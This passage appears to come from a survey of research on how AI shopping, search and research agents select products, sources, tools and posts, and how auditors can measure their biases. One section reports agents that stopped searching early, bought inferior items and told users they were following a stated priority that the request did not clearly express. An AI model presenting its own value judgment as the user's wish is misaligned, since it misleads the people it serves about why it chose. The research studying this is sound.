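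Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop in which Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner. Moving it to the second or third place in the top row made a purchase about five times as likely, while moving it to the top left corner brought only half that gain. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

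These position preferences look like accidents of how the models process text. A mild preference for the top row would make some sense for a buyer who didn't know that the researchers had shuffled the page, because real shops often put popular or well-matched products near the top. But that can't explain why one model favours the third item in a list, or why two models shopping on the same pages have opposite preferences. Buyers also don't value an item's position for its own sake. The preferences still affect people, because they give whoever arranges the page influence over the purchase.

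The effect of position may also depend on how much computation a developer pays for. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that position affected the final choice mostly at the lower levels.

### Names and credentials

A source's name, unlike its position, can carry real information. Khan and colleagues tested how much names alone affect choices in twelve models from six companies. They wrote pairs of short news stories on the same topic, had ChatGPT paraphrase each of a set of research abstracts twice, so that neither version was the human original, and prepared product listings with the same name, price and description. Then they attached different sources to the two items in each pair. The sources included 20 news outlets from each of the political left, centre and right, the ten leading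 publications in each of five research fields, and 70 online shops. Each source met every other one equally often, so its score could simply be its share of wins:

$$P(s_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the model preferred source $i$ to source $j$. A source whose name made no difference would score 50%.

The scores depended heavily on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* scored 96% on health papers and 19% on computer vision papers, and the electronics chain Best Buy scored 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Both patterns are sensible. The instructions also made names relevant, because the task was to choose the news story with the better journalistic standards, the paper more suitable for a university seminar, or the product with the better "overall quality and reliability".

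Other results are harder to defend as inference. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a well-known machine translation conference. Khan and colleagues suggest the models may have been responding to general prestige, or may not have known the conference.

Models also treated the same source differently depending on how the label identified it. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its ordinary name, but in only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it gave the address of its X page. The model probably did not connect the handle with the organisation. Trusting posts on X less than published articles would be reasonable, but it is a less likely explanation because the text was a news story in every case. Connecting a handle with the wrong organisation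 would be a worse mistake for users, since a stranger could gain an agent's trust by registering a handle that resembles a respected name.

In a further test, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favoured publications with a higher h5-index, the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of a publication's articles from the past five years have at least $h$ citations each. Their choices among news outlets were erratic. Some models favoured outlets with more followers and others favoured those with fewer, which could reflect different beliefs about what popularity indicates. But models also weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its founding year or the number of years since, and no belief about older outlets could justify this because both labels give the same information.

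It is unclear where these preferences come from. Larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another, which is consistent with training on similar web text. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same base, Llama-3.1-8B, had markedly different preferences after different final training. Khan and colleagues also counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high.

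When two items are equally good, a model can choose the same source 97% of the time without any single choice leaving the user worse off. A high score therefore does not show how much the model would sacrifice for a favoured name. Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring that sacrifice with real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. The researchers shuffled the order of the articles and either hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them so that, for example, a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

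Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist articles more often than right-leaning ones. Anyone counting those choices might conclude that the models prefer left-wing views. But showing the names widened the gap, and swapping them noticeably shifted the choices towards whichever articles now carried the favoured names. Right-leaning articles did get chosen when they appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Khan and colleagues conclude that trust in particular outlets accounts for much of the apparent political leaning. (An instruction not to favour any source did little to change it.)

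Swapping the outlets' names separates the effect of the name from that of the article's content. It can't separate the effect of an outlet's reputation for accuracy from that of its politics, because both change with the name. To do that, researchers would need outlets that differ in only one of the two, such as newspapers with equal reputations for accuracy but opposing politics. Some of the gap remained when the names were hidden. This could reflect political preference or differences in the writing, since the three articles were real and nobody had matched them for quality.

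### Paying for a better rating

The models that Besbes and colleagues tested preferred cheaper products, higher ratings and more reviews, as most shoppers would. The value judgment lies in how much of one an agent gives up for another. GPT-4.1's weights on price and rating imply that it would be as likely to buy a $25 item rated 4.6 as a $15 item rated 4.5, if everything else were equal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the higher-rated item would have to be priced at only about $19 to be equally likely to be chosen. A user who asks for "a toothpaste" has not chosen either tradeoff, and shoppers on tight budgets would probably object to GPT-4.1's.

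Choices still depend partly on beliefs. An agent might pay more for a slightly higher rating because it thinks ratings are a good guide to quality, though Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that they often aren't. As with source preferences, telling the agent how reliable the ratings are would help to distinguish a mistaken belief about ratings from a taste for quality.

Some agents may also not trade one attribute off against another at all. In the experiment with two browser tabs, o4 Mini was 81 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 30 points when ratings differed and by 93 points when they were equal. When Cherep and colleagues edited the pages to make the prices equal too, the preference for the originally cheaper product largely disappeared, so the models had been responding to the price itself and not to something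 correlated with it. The researchers think many models compare ratings first and use price mainly to break ties. Making the differences larger had little further effect, which also suggests such a rule. If an agent works this way, the exchange rates in the table are averages that may badly mispredict a particular purchase.

Khan and colleagues tested models on real offers from Amazon, where several sellers often list the same product, and found similar differences between them. With no instructions about what to prioritise, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price than the other models, and Mistral-Nemo gave more weight to sellers' ratings and positive feedback. The models seldom chose the seller that Amazon's algorithm picks as the default. That algorithm strongly favours items that Amazon sells or ships.

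That algorithm is a reason for caution about the "overall pick" tag. It is reasonable to trust a shop's endorsement if the shop chooses products on merit, but if it chooses them for profit, an agent that pays 92% more for a tagged product will also serve the shop's interests. The small penalty for sponsored products is easier to defend, since an advertisement shows only that somebody paid for the space.

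Sellers' own claims deserve even less trust, but models respond to some of them selectively. In the experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, a claim that audio experts recommended a product was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones to GPT-4o, but only 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine. An endorsement from the right kind of expert was worth 21.6% of the coffee machine's price. As in the journal results, the model gives weight to expertise only where it is relevant. A careful buyer would still discount an unchecked recommendation written by the seller.

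Wording alone can affect a model's choice. One product's description stated that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and another's expressed the same fact by stating that one out of ten returns it. GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for the product with the first description, while Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference between them.

### Tools that do the same job

Agents choose among services as well as products. An agent that needs a weather forecast may be able to get one from several online tools, whose providers often charge for each request. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five tools, with each group covering one job, such as forecasting or translation. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

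If the model's choices were even, each tool would receive one fifth of them. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the departure from this as

$$\delta_{\text{API}}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac15\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share that went to tool $i$. If one tool receives 60% of the choices and the others 10% each, $\delta_{\text{API}}$ is 0.4, which means that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares even. A second measure, $\delta_{\text{pos}}$, applies the same formula to places in the list.

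Averaged over the ten groups, $\delta_{\text{API}}$ ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the lowest score on one measure and the highest on the other partly because the tools were rotated through the list. Under this rotation, a model that always picked the first tool listed would pick all five tools equally often, and one that always picked the same tool would pick every position equally often. A low score on one measure therefore suggests fairness only if the other is also low.

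The best single predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request. That is a reasonable basis for choosing, since a tool with a matching description can probably do the job. But a tool's seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity. When the researchers replaced the names and descriptions with random text, some bias remained, although the models then had almost no information for choosing between tools.

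Familiarity may partly explain which tools models choose. Blankenstein and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with details of one language-identification tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, but reached only 12.8% by the end. The tool had not improved, so the model favoured it only because it had seen more text about it. Outside the laboratory, the amount people have written about a tool may be some guide to its quality, but favouring familiar tools also rewards companies for being old or well publicised.

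Another part of the study makes it less likely that models pick a favourite because they don't realise the other tools would work. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to list every tool that could handle a request, it found 89% of the suitable ones and almost never included an unsuitable one. Choosing at random from its list made the tools' shares of selections much more even. Whether even shares are desirable depends on how alike the tools are. All five in a group could answer the request, but they might differ in speed, reliability or price, and a user would then rather have the best one than a random one.

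### Posts without a reader

Selecting social media posts is closer to the filtering agents do in research, because the model must reduce a long list to a short one. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lists of 100 real posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models saw only the text, without authors' names or numbers of likes. Five versions of the instructions asked for posts that were informative, engaging, popular, interesting to a general audience or likely to start a debate, and a sixth simply said "Rank these posts." All six also told the model to rank the posts from most to least relevant, but none described a reader. The study ran 5,400 trials.

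Whether the models favoured toxic posts depended on the instructions. When asked for engaging posts, Claude and Gemini chose ones that scored 0.14 and 0.12 higher than the pool on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. When asked for informative posts, both chose ones that scored about 0.10 lower. Rude posts attract replies, so a model that picks them when asked for engagement is making a plausible prediction, while whoever wrote the instruction made the value judgment by asking for engagement.

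The bare instruction to rank the posts is more revealing, because the model has to supply the standard. It produced the second-strongest leaning towards polarising posts, 0.21 above the pool on another scale from 0 to 1. The request for posts that would start a debate produced the strongest, at 0.23. Pagan and colleagues conclude that a model's default behaviour is "itself a form of editorial choice".

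That conclusion seems right, but the models may not have been selecting for polarisation. The same automatic classifier assigned both the polarisation scores and the topics. Average polarisation scores on the three platforms were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82, and the shares of posts about news and social concerns were 45%, 78% and 82%. The score may therefore largely reflect whether a post is about public affairs. Compared with the pool, the models did choose a larger share of posts about news and social concerns and a smaller share about daily life. A reader who wanted to keep up with friends would want the opposite, so this would still be a value judgment, though a less alarming one than a preference for polarising posts.

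On Twitter/X, the models also favoured left-leaning authors, who wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool but about 27% of those selected, a rise of 9.0 percentage points. Right-leaning authors' share fell by 4.2 points, from 43.4% to about 39%. Right-leaning authors therefore still had the larger share of selected posts, although Pagan and colleagues describe the result as inverting the platform's political composition. The tilt was largest when the models were asked for debate, and almost vanished when they were asked for posts that would be popular.

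The models saw no names, so they could not have been relying on trusted ones, as they partly were with the AllSides articles. Something in the text must have produced the tilt. It could be political opinion, or a feature such as subject or vocabulary that happened to be more common among left-leaning authors in this sample (the selected posts also used longer words). The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers drew the lists at random but did not alter the posts. A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same post, with the same subject, length and tone. The authors' politics are also uncertain, because two small language models inferred them from profiles and sample posts, and failed to classify more than a third of the authors.

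### Someone else's menu

The models in these experiments are mostly old or small. Among those whose size is public, the largest that Khan and colleagues tested has 14.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the version of GPT-4.1 they used most is a reduced one. Source preferences were stronger in their larger models, so bigger systems might show even stronger ones, but extrapolating that far is risky. Besbes and colleagues later reported the same broad pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which newer models have since replaced. These models were less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose products the shop endorsed, while the effect of a product's position differed between models. An update could also drastically change which products a model bought. The directions of these effects are therefore safer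 to rely on than their sizes.

The menus are also artificial. Buecheler and colleagues required their chat models to answer with a single word, "Left" or "Right", so a model could not reply that the products were equally good or ask about the buyer's budget. When a model has to choose between equal options, a trivial detail may decide its choice but might have no influence when more is at stake. Price-equivalents help to detect this. In the same experiments, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but would pay a premium of only 1.6% for it.

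In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the options the model would see, such as eight toothpastes, two articles or a hundred posts. The traveller's agent in Lisbon largely determines its own options by wording its searches and deciding which results to open, and it may drop a site before comparing anything. A preference measured with fixed options could grow in those conditions if the agent searches mainly on sites it already favours, or disappear if the search engine returns only one good option.

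## Audits of complete searches

A complete search is harder to audit than a choice from a fixed menu, because what an agent finds early affects what it looks for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started pairs of runs from the same first query over the same documents. The ranking put documents supporting a claim first in one run and documents opposing it first in the other. By the fourth search, 63.9% of runs had moved to different queries from their partners, and 75% had selected a different sequence of documents.

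An agent may also judge results differently when they come from its own query. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 245 searches whose results three annotators agreed were irrelevant, so the right response was to search again. Almost all the models were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when these appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed the model running the search. Only the second version contained a search call, which may itself prompt a model to open a page, so having written the query may not explain the whole difference. An agent that persists with a bad query can seem to favour the kind of page that the query returns.

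Sources also differ in quality, so an auditor can't simply count how often an agent picks each one. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), which reviews audits of AI search engines, warns that the pages a system cites are not a complete record of the pages it retrieved, so researchers need the agent's trajectory to find out what it passed over.

### Rating websites from live searches

The study of source preference by Song and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to account for differences in quality. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. The hotel requests were the 214 from HotelQuEST and 572 copies of them with the city changed. Each agent wrote a query, received up to ten live web results, and either selected as many as it liked or searched again. It saw the title, web address and a short extract of each result,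 but could not open pages.

The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. A language model judged which requirements each item met, and it agreed with human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position, which took ten runs for a list of ten results. To compare an Amazon rug with a Walmart rug, for example, they checked whether the agent selected each rug when it appeared in a given position. If the agent selected only one, that rug's site won the comparison for that position. If it selected both or neither, the result was a tie.

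A site's share of wins would depend on which sites it happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating: beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. The model gives each site $s$ a rating $\beta_s$, with the average site at zero. Against that average site, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions $e^{\beta_s}$, $1$ and $\nu e^{\beta_s/2}$, where $\nu$ reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

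$$\tau_s=\frac{e^{\beta_s}-1}{e^{\beta_s}+1+\nu e^{\beta_s/2}}.$$

For example, if $\beta_s = 0.69$ and $\nu = 2$, the site wins 34% of comparisons, loses 17% and ties the rest. Its score is 0.17, meaning agents select its items 17 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

Every model significantly favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most frequent sites in each domain, the median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences were largely similar across models. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which sells much the same things. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Qwen3.5-27B's scores were +21 for Booking.com and −18 for Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

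The accuracy of these scores depends on the matching. The researchers had a language model strip subjective words from hotel requests to leave requirements that a judge could check. "Good breakfast" became "breakfast", and "quiet" was removed. Two Lisbon hotels could therefore count as equally suitable even if one stood above a bar that played music until 3 a.m. An agent that noticed this and chose the other hotel would seem to favour the website that listed it. Such differences should mostly average out over thousands of pairs, unless one site's hotels are quieter or its extracts mention noise more often.

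### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues tested whether an item's source would lead agents to select it over a more suitable one. They paired items that met the same requirements, except that one item met one more. They counted an inversion when the agent selected only the less suitable item, and calculated inversions as a share of the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

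| Site of the less suitable item | Site of the more suitable item | Inversions (median) | Range across models and domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% | 48–97% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% | 9–35% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% | 0–13% |

The middle row is the baseline. When the data showed no strong preference for or against either site, agents still chose the item that met fewer requirements about a fifth of the time, because they or the judge made mistakes or because the item had some other merit. That rate more than tripled when the pairing of sites favoured the item and fell almost to zero when the pairing disfavoured it. Being on a dispreferred site generally hurt an item more than being on a preferred site helped it.

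Users did not necessarily lose out two-thirds of the time. Among the 20 most frequent sites in the shopping results, the six that models mostly avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. Someone who wants to buy a rug may well prefer a shop's page that confirms three requirements to a Pinterest post that confirms four. Models also avoided Medium, a blogging site, when the request was for academic papers. Inversions between two booking sites or two large retailers would be much better evidence of harm than a rate that also includes cases like these.

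Song and colleagues also classified the sites using the same runs in which they counted inversions. If agents favoured a site's items for some unrecorded reason, that site would tend both to be labelled "preferred" and to have more inversions in its favour. This probably widens the gap somewhat, but is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 68% against 2%.

### Hiding and swapping the names

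An agent could favour Booking.com's listings because of the name or because of something else, such as how the site writes its descriptions. To separate these, Song and colleagues replayed the searches of 11 models with the web addresses removed and the site names in the text replaced by "the website". Restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavoured sites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

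Typical scores for the leading sites were +15 and −18, so the names seem to explain only part of the preference. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of sites. The rest of the preference must come from the titles and extracts. It may reflect real differences in quality that the list of requirements missed, or a preference for a certain style of listing.

In a second test, the researchers took two equally suitable items, one from a preferred site and one from a disfavoured site, and swapped their web addresses without changing the text. The agent had to choose exactly one, and each item appeared in both positions under both addresses. For products, all 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the preferred address, by 19 to 65 percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick showed the largest effect, choosing the product with the preferred address 82% of the time.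 The effect was smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points), and for three models the hotel effect was not statistically clear.

Because the text stayed the same, the address must have caused these differences. As in the experiments with fixed menus, the forced choice partly explains their size, since an agent in the original searches could have selected both items. The swap also can't show that the agent was wrong to take the address into account. A hotel listing on a booking site probably leads to a room that the user can reserve, but the same text on Facebook may not.

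### How a site becomes a shortcut

In one run, a user wanted a machine-washable Star Wars shirt for under $50. Neither of two listings gave a price, so the agent chose the one from Walmart based on the site's reputation for low prices. Song and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to make such inferences, and whether the model would then still favour the site when it didn't need to guess.

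The researchers trained three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Each of the 5,000 training pairs contained two real products, one of which met exactly one more requirement than the other, and the better answer was always to select that product. The researchers replaced the products' real site names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name appeared on the better product 50% of the time in one version of the training, 80% in a second and 20% in a third.

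They then tested the models on products that met the same requirements. The models chose each invented site about half the time before training, and still did after the evenly balanced training. They chose the favoured site in 70% to 75% of cases after the 80% version, and in 25% to 29% after the 20% version. The training did not reward the name itself, but relying partly on the name can improve the score of a model that sometimes misjudges requirements, though it would not help a model that judged them perfectly. These models kept relying on the name when it no longer helped.

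The same method changed an existing preference in the models. Before this training, all three chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of matched pairs. Balanced training reduced this to 50% to 52%, and training in which Amazon usually had the worse product reduced it to 18% to 25%.

The experiment shows one way source preferences can arise, but companies do not publish enough about their training data to confirm that the preferences of large commercial models arose this way. Consistent with this explanation, among the 20 sites that appeared most often for each model, those whose items satisfied more requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. Trusting the preferred sites is therefore often a reasonable guess when a listing leaves something out, but it becomes a bias when the listings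 already contain everything the user asked about.

### What agents never look at

Song and colleagues could compare only items that appeared in the agent's results. An audit of a whole search also has to consider items further down the list. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces where they could audit whole searches. For each request, exactly one product met every requirement and was also the best on every preference the user had expressed, so they didn't need a judge of quality to trade off, for example, a laptop's battery life against its weight.

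The researchers ran each task in two versions of the same marketplace. One presented the products neutrally, and the other promoted a random set of products that never included the best one, using common commercial techniques such as sponsored placement, biased ranking, late disclosure of costs and claims of scarcity. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the promotional version. For GPT-5.6-Sol at its low reasoning setting, sponsored placement alone cut the rate from 100% to 63.3%. Real shops sometimes promote the product that suits the customer, so these figures describe unfavourable conditions.

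Prominence affected both which products the agents inspected and which they bought. In one test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

A larger version of the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages. With neutral presentation, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs. With the commercial techniques, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the basic requirements. The user had asked for the best product on stated measures, so stopping early was a failure to do the task. If the request had left open how thoroughly to search, stopping early could have been a fair judgment about how much time the purchase deserved.

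The best laptop was both the lightest and the longest-lasting, but an agent that stopped before reaching it had to choose between a lighter laptop and a longer-lasting one. Li and colleagues varied which of the two preferences the request mentioned first. Agents bought the inspected product that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. They often explained that the user wanted to prioritise that preference. People do sometimes mention what matters most to them first, but the order is weak evidence for this value judgment, which the agent presented as the user's own.

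Position has a less extreme effect in ordinary rankings. In Wadi and Ma's shopping sessions, agents searched more extensively than human shoppers did in field data. Agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, as people were, but the drop was smaller, and they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern not seen in people. This resembles language models' known tendency to make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Some models also disfavour the middle listings in the final choice, though less so with more reasoning.

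A seller in the middle of the page therefore loses business for a reason that is unrelated to the seller and that no user would endorse. An auditor who checked only which of the opened products an agent bought would miss part of this loss. Mid-page listings might even seem to do well if the agent opened only the few whose titles closely matched the request.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistants look for businesses and receive proposals from them. It reports that a business's place in the search results had fairly modest effects, but that every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. A business competing for such customers would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its offer.

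### Evidence that leans one way

When an agent researches a question, the items it selects are pieces of evidence, and a biased selection can lead to a wrong conclusion even if every citation is accurate. Suppose there are ten documents about whether a drug works, five in favour and five against. Score each favourable document +1 and each unfavourable one −1. The average over all ten is 0. If an agent opens four documents and three are favourable, the average of what it has read is

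$$\frac{1+1+1-1}{4}=0.5.$$

The agent could summarise all four documents faithfully and still give its user an overly positive impression. Xiao and colleagues call the complete set of documents the "candidate pool" and the average over the documents an agent reads the "Opened Mean". They asked how an auditor could estimate the pool's average, which is 0 in this case, from the record of a search in which the agent read only some of the documents.

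Their method starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search from features such as its topic. It then corrects the average prediction, $\bar m$, using the documents that the agent actually read:

$$\hat\theta=\bar m+\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the true score of the document read in round $t$, and $m_t$ is its predicted score. $N$ is the number of documents in the pool, $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, and $T$ is the number that took place. The probability that the search would pick that document in that round is $p_t$, and the probability that it would reach that round is $s_t$. Dividing by both gives more weight to documents that the search was unlikely to reach. For example, if the search had a 50% chance of reaching the third round, a document read in that round counts double.

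In the drug example, suppose the predictions are all 0 and the search always lasts four rounds. In each round it has a 15% chance of picking each favourable document and a 5% chance of picking each unfavourable one, and it may pick the same document twice. Each favourable document then gets a weight of $1/(10\times0.15)=2/3$ and each unfavourable one a weight of $1/(10\times0.05)=2$. The three favourable documents contribute 2 in total and the unfavourable one contributes −2, so the corrected estimate is 0, the correct value.

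Xiao and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of selection. A single run can still be far off. If the same search had picked two documents of each kind, the Opened Mean would have been 0, the correct value, but the corrected estimate would have been −0.67. To limit this variation, the researchers move the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction.

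Weighting can't correct for documents that the search could never have reached, so the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. When 30% of the pool is out of reach, the range spans 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one simulation, the search could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range always contained the right answer, but it must have covered nearly the whole scale.

### How much the correction helps

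The main test used 200 questions and 3,169 candidate studies from MS2, a collection based on systematic reviews of medical studies. Two language models searched for four rounds each. Compared with the Opened Mean, which is the simple average of what the agent had read, the correction reduced the average error by 9.2%, from 0.174 to 0.158. The estimate also changed 39.4% less when the researchers switched between ranking supporting studies first and ranking opposing studies first. Without the step that pulls estimates back towards the prediction, the correction had an error of 0.189, which was worse than the Opened Mean.

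The gains were much larger for Open Deep Research, a publicly available research agent. Xiao and colleagues ran it on 36 debatable claims, each with supporting and opposing documents. After two searches, the error fell by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of document order fell by 87.2%. However, the advance predictions alone, which use nothing the agent read, had an error of 0.240 and did not depend on document order. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting the pool, and the recorded probabilities added little.

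In another test on the same kind of claims, with up to ten rounds of search, a simpler method was more accurate than the correction. It moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average answer on a separate set of questions, and had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for the correction. The corrected estimate also pointed in the wrong direction more often than the plain Opened Mean (52% of the time against 42%), although it was much less sensitive to document order. The correction is probably more useful for showing that a search was lopsided than for estimating what the evidence supports.

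This kind of audit is also hard to apply to the products people use, because the auditor needs to know every document the agent might have read and the exact probability of each choice. Xiao and colleagues obtained these by replacing the public agent's search tool with one that drew on a fixed collection and recorded the probabilities. In the ten-round test, a program they wrote chose the documents using factors such as word overlap with the query, the direction of the evidence and the ranking they had imposed. The language model wrote the queries and advised on when to stop. A slant in what such a system reads may therefore come from the program's rules as much as from any tendency of the model.

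### Changing the search to see what it did

The corrected estimates can't show how two agents' habits differ. Suppose two agents search the same pool. One ranks favourable documents first and has an Opened Mean of 0.5, while the other ranks unfavourable ones first and has an Opened Mean of −0.5. A perfect correction turns both figures into the pool's average, 0, even though the agents read very different evidence. Xiao and colleagues proved more generally that any method that recovers the pool's average whatever the search policy must also erase the effect of changing that policy.

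To measure the effect, researchers have to change the policy and rerun the search. Xiao and colleagues varied how the search chose which document to read and when to stop. The agent read documents chosen either by its usual process or uniformly at random, and it stopped either when it decided to or after ten rounds. They ran each of the four combinations three times on 200 medical questions with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 searches.

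The effect of document selection was fairly repeatable across runs of the same question, scoring 0.68 for one model and 0.69 for the other on a measure where 1 means perfect consistency. For a given question, the usual selection process tended to push what the agent read in the same direction each time. Differences between corrected estimates were only weakly correlated with these effects (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24).

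The effect of stopping scored only about 0.10, so it was mostly noise. The researchers defined this effect as the change from letting the agent stop when documents arrived in random order. Under those conditions, stopping after five documents instead of ten makes the average less precise but is unlikely to bias it. But when the order is biased, as in the marketplaces that Li and colleagues built, stopping on the first page can decide the outcome.

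### The auditor's own judgments

An audit has to compare the agent with some standard, and choosing that standard involves the same kind of judgment that the audit is meant to detect. Song and colleagues considered only the results that each agent's query returned. This suits a study of how agents choose among results, but it cannot count a small guesthouse's website as neglected if no query ever brings it up. Their scores are also relative to the average site in the data. If the results had contained fewer social media posts, that average would have been higher and some "preferred" sites might have become neutral.

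Xiao and colleagues state that their pool is neither the whole web nor the truth about a question. A pool of clinical trials leaves out patients' accounts of side effects, which may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a drug. A pool of everything online would include those accounts, along with advertisements and copied articles. The scores also involve a choice, because for the medical questions a study's score reflected whether an outcome went up or down, not by how much or whether patients benefited.

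The result of an audit also depends on how the documents are weighted. Xiao and colleagues counted every document equally, which they describe as a convention, but their method also allows weights for quality or for duplicated sources. In the example of the ten drug documents, equal weighting gives an average of 0. Suppose all five favourable documents report the same trial, while the unfavourable ones report five different trials. Counting each trial once gives one in favour and five against, an average of −0.67. If the favourable trial had 10,000 patients and the others had 100 each, weighting each trial by its number of patients gives about +0.9. The agent whose reading averaged 0.5 was too favourable under the first two weightings and not favourable enough under the third.

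## Comparisons with what people treat as important

An auditor can compare an agent's choices with people's instead of deciding alone what the agent should have picked. Researchers give many people a task and run each model on it many times, because people disagree and a model's answers vary. They leave the same details unspecified for both and compare how often each choice occurs. For example, 70% of people might choose the more expensive of two shops, while a model might choose it in every run.

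Collecting people's answers is safer than trusting a researcher's idea of the right one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as morality, humour and social situations. Each question had one official answer, and people agreed with it only 69.7% of the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that such comparisons use a demographically representative sample of adults and give them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The proposal concerns tests of ability, but the choice of people matters even more in tests of values, where the right answer can depend on the country, as with how much to tip a waiter.

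### Thirty everyday tasks

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) used this design for 30 small jobs that people might give an assistant. Six models did every job 100 times, and 100 US crowdworkers each did every job once. The instructions included details relevant to privacy, charity or the environment, such as a flight's carbon emissions, but didn't ask anyone to consider these issues.

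All six models differed from the people by more than chance would readily explain on 21 of the 30 tasks, and some did on the other nine. The models differed among themselves on 27 tasks. In one of these, the user wanted a fruit basket that cost $50 at a farmers' market and $45 at a chain store. People chose the market 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose it, and the other five models did so at most 5% of the time.

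Several tasks required the kind of selection that an agent makes when it sets priorities or takes notes. (Where the table gives a range for people, the paper reports two slightly different figures.)

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight emails by urgency | Never ranked a coffee catch-up highly | Ranked it highly in 15% to 100% of runs |
| Cut $200 from a monthly budget | 66% cut restaurants most; some cut rent | Never cut rent |
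| Pick five of ten accolades to introduce a businessperson | 68% included one from outside work | Never included one |
| Summarise a job applicant in 50 words | 71% kept the volunteering | Most kept it more often |
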